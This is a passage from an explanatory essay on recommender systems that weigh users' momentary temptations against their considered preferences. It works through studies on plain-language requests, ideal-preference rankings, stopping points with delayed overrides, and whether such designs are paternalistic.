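The best recommendation depends on what she would do otherwise. Suppose she would open another app with an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 6, which gives it a choice score of 4.75. She would leave for that app if the platform offered her the lecture, so the documentary is best for her. Now suppose the alternative is sleep, with an enrichment of 9, a temptation of 3 and a choice score of 4.5. The documentary would keep her up, but she would turn down the lecture and go to sleep, so the platform serves her best by recommending the lecture.

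If people give enrichment the same weight in ratings as in choices, the last two columns of the table are identical and the platform can't separate value from temptation. If they rate more impulsively than they choose, the platform will mistake one for the other. For example, a user might spend a week deciding to see a film and then give it five stars while still laughing. The platform also needs to know the average value of users' alternatives, which the paper suggests measuring with brief surveys.

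The evidence again comes from simulations. One used real film ratings from the website MovieLens, but the researchers had to simulate which films people were offered. They also assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings, so the simulation doesn't test whether people reflect more when they rate.

A company that can separate value from temptation will also have an estimate of what each user finds hard to resist. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) simulates recommenders that try to get people to watch videos. A recommender with information only about users' irrationalities was as effective at this as one with information only about their preferences, though this is partly because the model treats the two symmetrically. Users benefited only when a video satisfied their preferences. A company could therefore use the same estimates to protect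 the 11 pm user or to exploit her.

### Letting her tell the recommender what she wants

Plain-language requests don't require the platform to infer which self she favours. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, add a term for the user's request to the usual ranking formula:

New score = usual score + w × (how well the item fits her request)

A language model judges the fit. Running it on millions of videos for every request would be too slow, so the researchers train a faster model to imitate its judgments.

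In the example from the first section, the motorway clip scored 4.18 and the lecture 2.56. Suppose the user asks for "things I'll be glad I learned", and the fit is 0.9 for the lecture and 0.1 for the clip. If w is 1, the clip still wins, by 4.28 to 3.46. The lecture wins only if w is above about 2. A company could therefore offer this control and mostly ignore it by keeping w low. Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms could let users set w themselves.

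They tested the system with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, who each spent eight minutes looking for films with it and eight minutes with only genre and decade filters. On a seven-point scale, people rated their control at 5.4 with requests and 4.4 without, and their satisfaction at 5.7 and 4.9. They marked 16% of the recommended films as interesting with requests and 14% without, not a significant difference. The study gave almost all the weight to the request and measured engagement by presses of an "Interested" button. It doesn't show how watch time would change if a video app gave requests that much weight.

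Requests can include conditions, such as no political content after 8 pm. The 11 pm user could bind herself by asking at breakfast for nothing gripping after eleven. But at 11:40 she could ask for more motorway clips, and if the recommender always follows the latest request, her momentary self will get its way every night. A request to stop after ten minutes is harder still to carry out, because the formula scores items one at a time and her complaint isn't about any particular item. Many people also won't make requests at all. Cunningham and colleagues found that few people use the controls platforms already offer, although the choices made with those controls tend to agree with surveys and quality scores.

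Without such controls, she can steer the feed only through what she watches. In Shirali's model, this is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. In a simplified example, suppose a tempting video is worth 2 to her and a better one 3, and she must refuse five tempting videos before the algorithm switches to better ones. She loses 10 by refusing them and then gains 1 per video, so steering is worthwhile only if she looks more than ten videos past the switch. If she could instead watch the five videos and press a "not for me" button after each, losing 0.2 per press, the first better video would make up her total loss of 1.

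The burden on the user is greater when other users like the tempting videos, because the algorithm initially assumes she is like them. It also falls on a present-biased user, who is the least likely to look far enough ahead.

People try to steer recommendations through what they engage with. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), researchers gave participants different descriptions of how the same algorithm learned their preferences, and the participants' behaviour changed a lot. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) describes a survey in which 32 of 100 people had engaged with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds. A platform that treats every click as a preference will misread some of the clicks people make to steer recommendations.

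### Ranking by what people ideally want

A platform can also predict what people would ideally want without waiting for them to ask. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. They used the answers to train models that predict both preferences from a person's reactions to other articles.

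They then recommended one article to each of 6,488 new participants, choosing it at random by one of three rules: the person's predicted actual preference, their predicted ideal preference, or chance. Both kinds of personalised recommendation did better than chance. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal recommendations differed:

| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
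|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The ideal rule was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual rule was more likely to recommend a paternity scandal. People in the ideal group also said they would pay 19% more for the service.

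This is the most direct evidence that a recommender can follow a different judgment from the one behind people's clicks, and that people feel better off when it does. But when people could choose between the recommended article and one picked at random from ten, 60% of the ideal group chose the random one, even though the recommended article was supposed to match their ideals. Everyone then had to read the recommended article whatever they had chosen, and a real feed can't make people do that. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, one of the researchers recalls ordering *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix, returning it unwatched four months later, and finally watching it on a 15-hour flight.

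The experiment also measured feelings immediately after a single article. Some people may have said that finance tips left them better off because that seemed like the right answer, and the word "ideally" can lead people to report standards that others have imposed on them. The lost enjoyment also matters, particularly for anyone who already has too little fun.

### Stopping points and overrides

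Recommending better videos can't help a user who wants to stop watching altogether. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models a user whose interest declines with long use, and proposes that the platform suggest breaks. The breaks are meant to sustain engagement over the long term, so they serve the platform's goal and may not match what the user endorses.

A company could instead stop recommending videos when another one would probably leave her worse off. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) proposes such a rule for outings. The system recommends an outing only if there is a high enough probability that its benefits will at least match its drawbacks. A second version compares the outing with the best one the user could have chosen. Suppose a video app used the first version and required a probability above 50%. If one more video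 will add 10 units to the user's tiredness, and the app estimates only a 20% chance that she will get at least 10 units of benefit from it, the app shows nothing. Uğurel and Yabe have tested their rules only in simulations, and the rules depend on the company's estimate of the user's welfare.

If she sets the stopping point herself, the app follows her plan and needs no such estimate. The difficulty is deciding when she may override it. The present-bias model suggests an answer. Suppose again that β is 0.5 and another video means 10 units of tiredness tomorrow. The app could allow an override at once, after a 20-minute wait, or never:

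| Override | Video worth 6 | Video worth 15 |
|---|---|---|
| At once | She watches (6 − 5 = +1) | She watches (15 − 5 = +10) |
| After a wait | She stops (0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2) | She waits and watches (0.5 × (15 − 10) = +2.5) |
| Never | She stops | She stops |

When she planned her evening, she would have wanted to skip the first video and watch the second. Only the wait produces both results. It puts both the pleasure and the tiredness in the future, so at 11:40 she judges the video much as she would have that morning.

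This works only if 20 minutes is long enough for the pleasure to stop feeling immediate. She might also ask for more time just in case, expecting to turn it down, and then find the video just as tempting when the time arrives. The app could make this less likely by having her name the video she wants when she asks, so that she isn't requesting an open-ended session. If she spends the wait on another app, the delay may only move the problem to that app.

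A user could also agree on exceptions with the recommender in advance, such as two late nights a week or any film a friend sends. This gives her some freedom in the moment without letting her rewrite the plan on the spot. Changes to the plan could take effect the next day, as they did in *Digital Addiction*. Even a lock she asked for should let urgent messages through.

### Is this paternalism?

Several of these methods replace what a user clicks on with what somebody thinks is good for her. *Recommendation and Temptation* compares its approach to "libertarian paternalism", steering people towards better choices while leaving them free to choose otherwise, but denies that its recommender is really paternalistic. It argues that any recommender has to serve either the self that values enrichment or the self that gives in to temptation, so the designer is only choosing "which 'self' to serve".

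This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that ranking by engagement is neutral. A ranking has to put something first, and even a newest-first feed favours accounts that post often. But that doesn't mean all rankings respect the user equally. She can inspect and change a request she wrote herself, but she may never learn that a model has classed her favourite videos as temptations. If the model is wrong, the company has overruled her because of its own mistake.

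The paper also suggests letting users choose at the start between its recommender and one based on engagement. It predicts that they would always choose its own, because that recommender serves the self making the choice. This makes the choice weak evidence, since asking at breakfast favours the long-run self, just as asking at 11:10 favours the momentary one. A fairer test would ask at both times, and again after a month with each recommender.

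Khambatta and colleagues answer a different version of the paternalism charge. Ordinary nudges require somebody to decide what is best for everyone, but the researchers' models predict each person's own ideals. They also propose letting people say how often they want to see particular topics. This makes the method less paternalistic, provided people can correct the predictions.

### Which measures depend on the cause?

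A company or regulator may have to act before anyone knows whether ordinary weakness or exploitation explains a user's late nights. Some measures make sense either way:

| Measure | If the cause is ordinary weakness | If the system exploits her weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys about whole sessions | Help | Help, if the company can't choose the timing to suit itself |
| Stopping points with a delayed override | Help | Help, unless the feed adapts to them |
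| Autoplay off until she turns it on | Helps | Helps |
| Plain-language requests | Help if she makes them in advance | Help only if they get enough weight |
| Estimating what tempts each user | Could help | Gives the company a better tool |
| Removing inputs that reveal when she is susceptible | Does little, and may make recommendations worse | Removes part of the cause |

The first four also help if the company means well and has misread her behaviour. Inferring her temptations is a sensible remedy for an honest mistake, but a company that already profits from her weakness shouldn't do this without outside checks. Removing inputs such as the time of day is worthwhile only if an audit shows that they contribute to the problem.

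For someone who uses an app only because her friends do, a stopping point might help only if the whole group adopted it.
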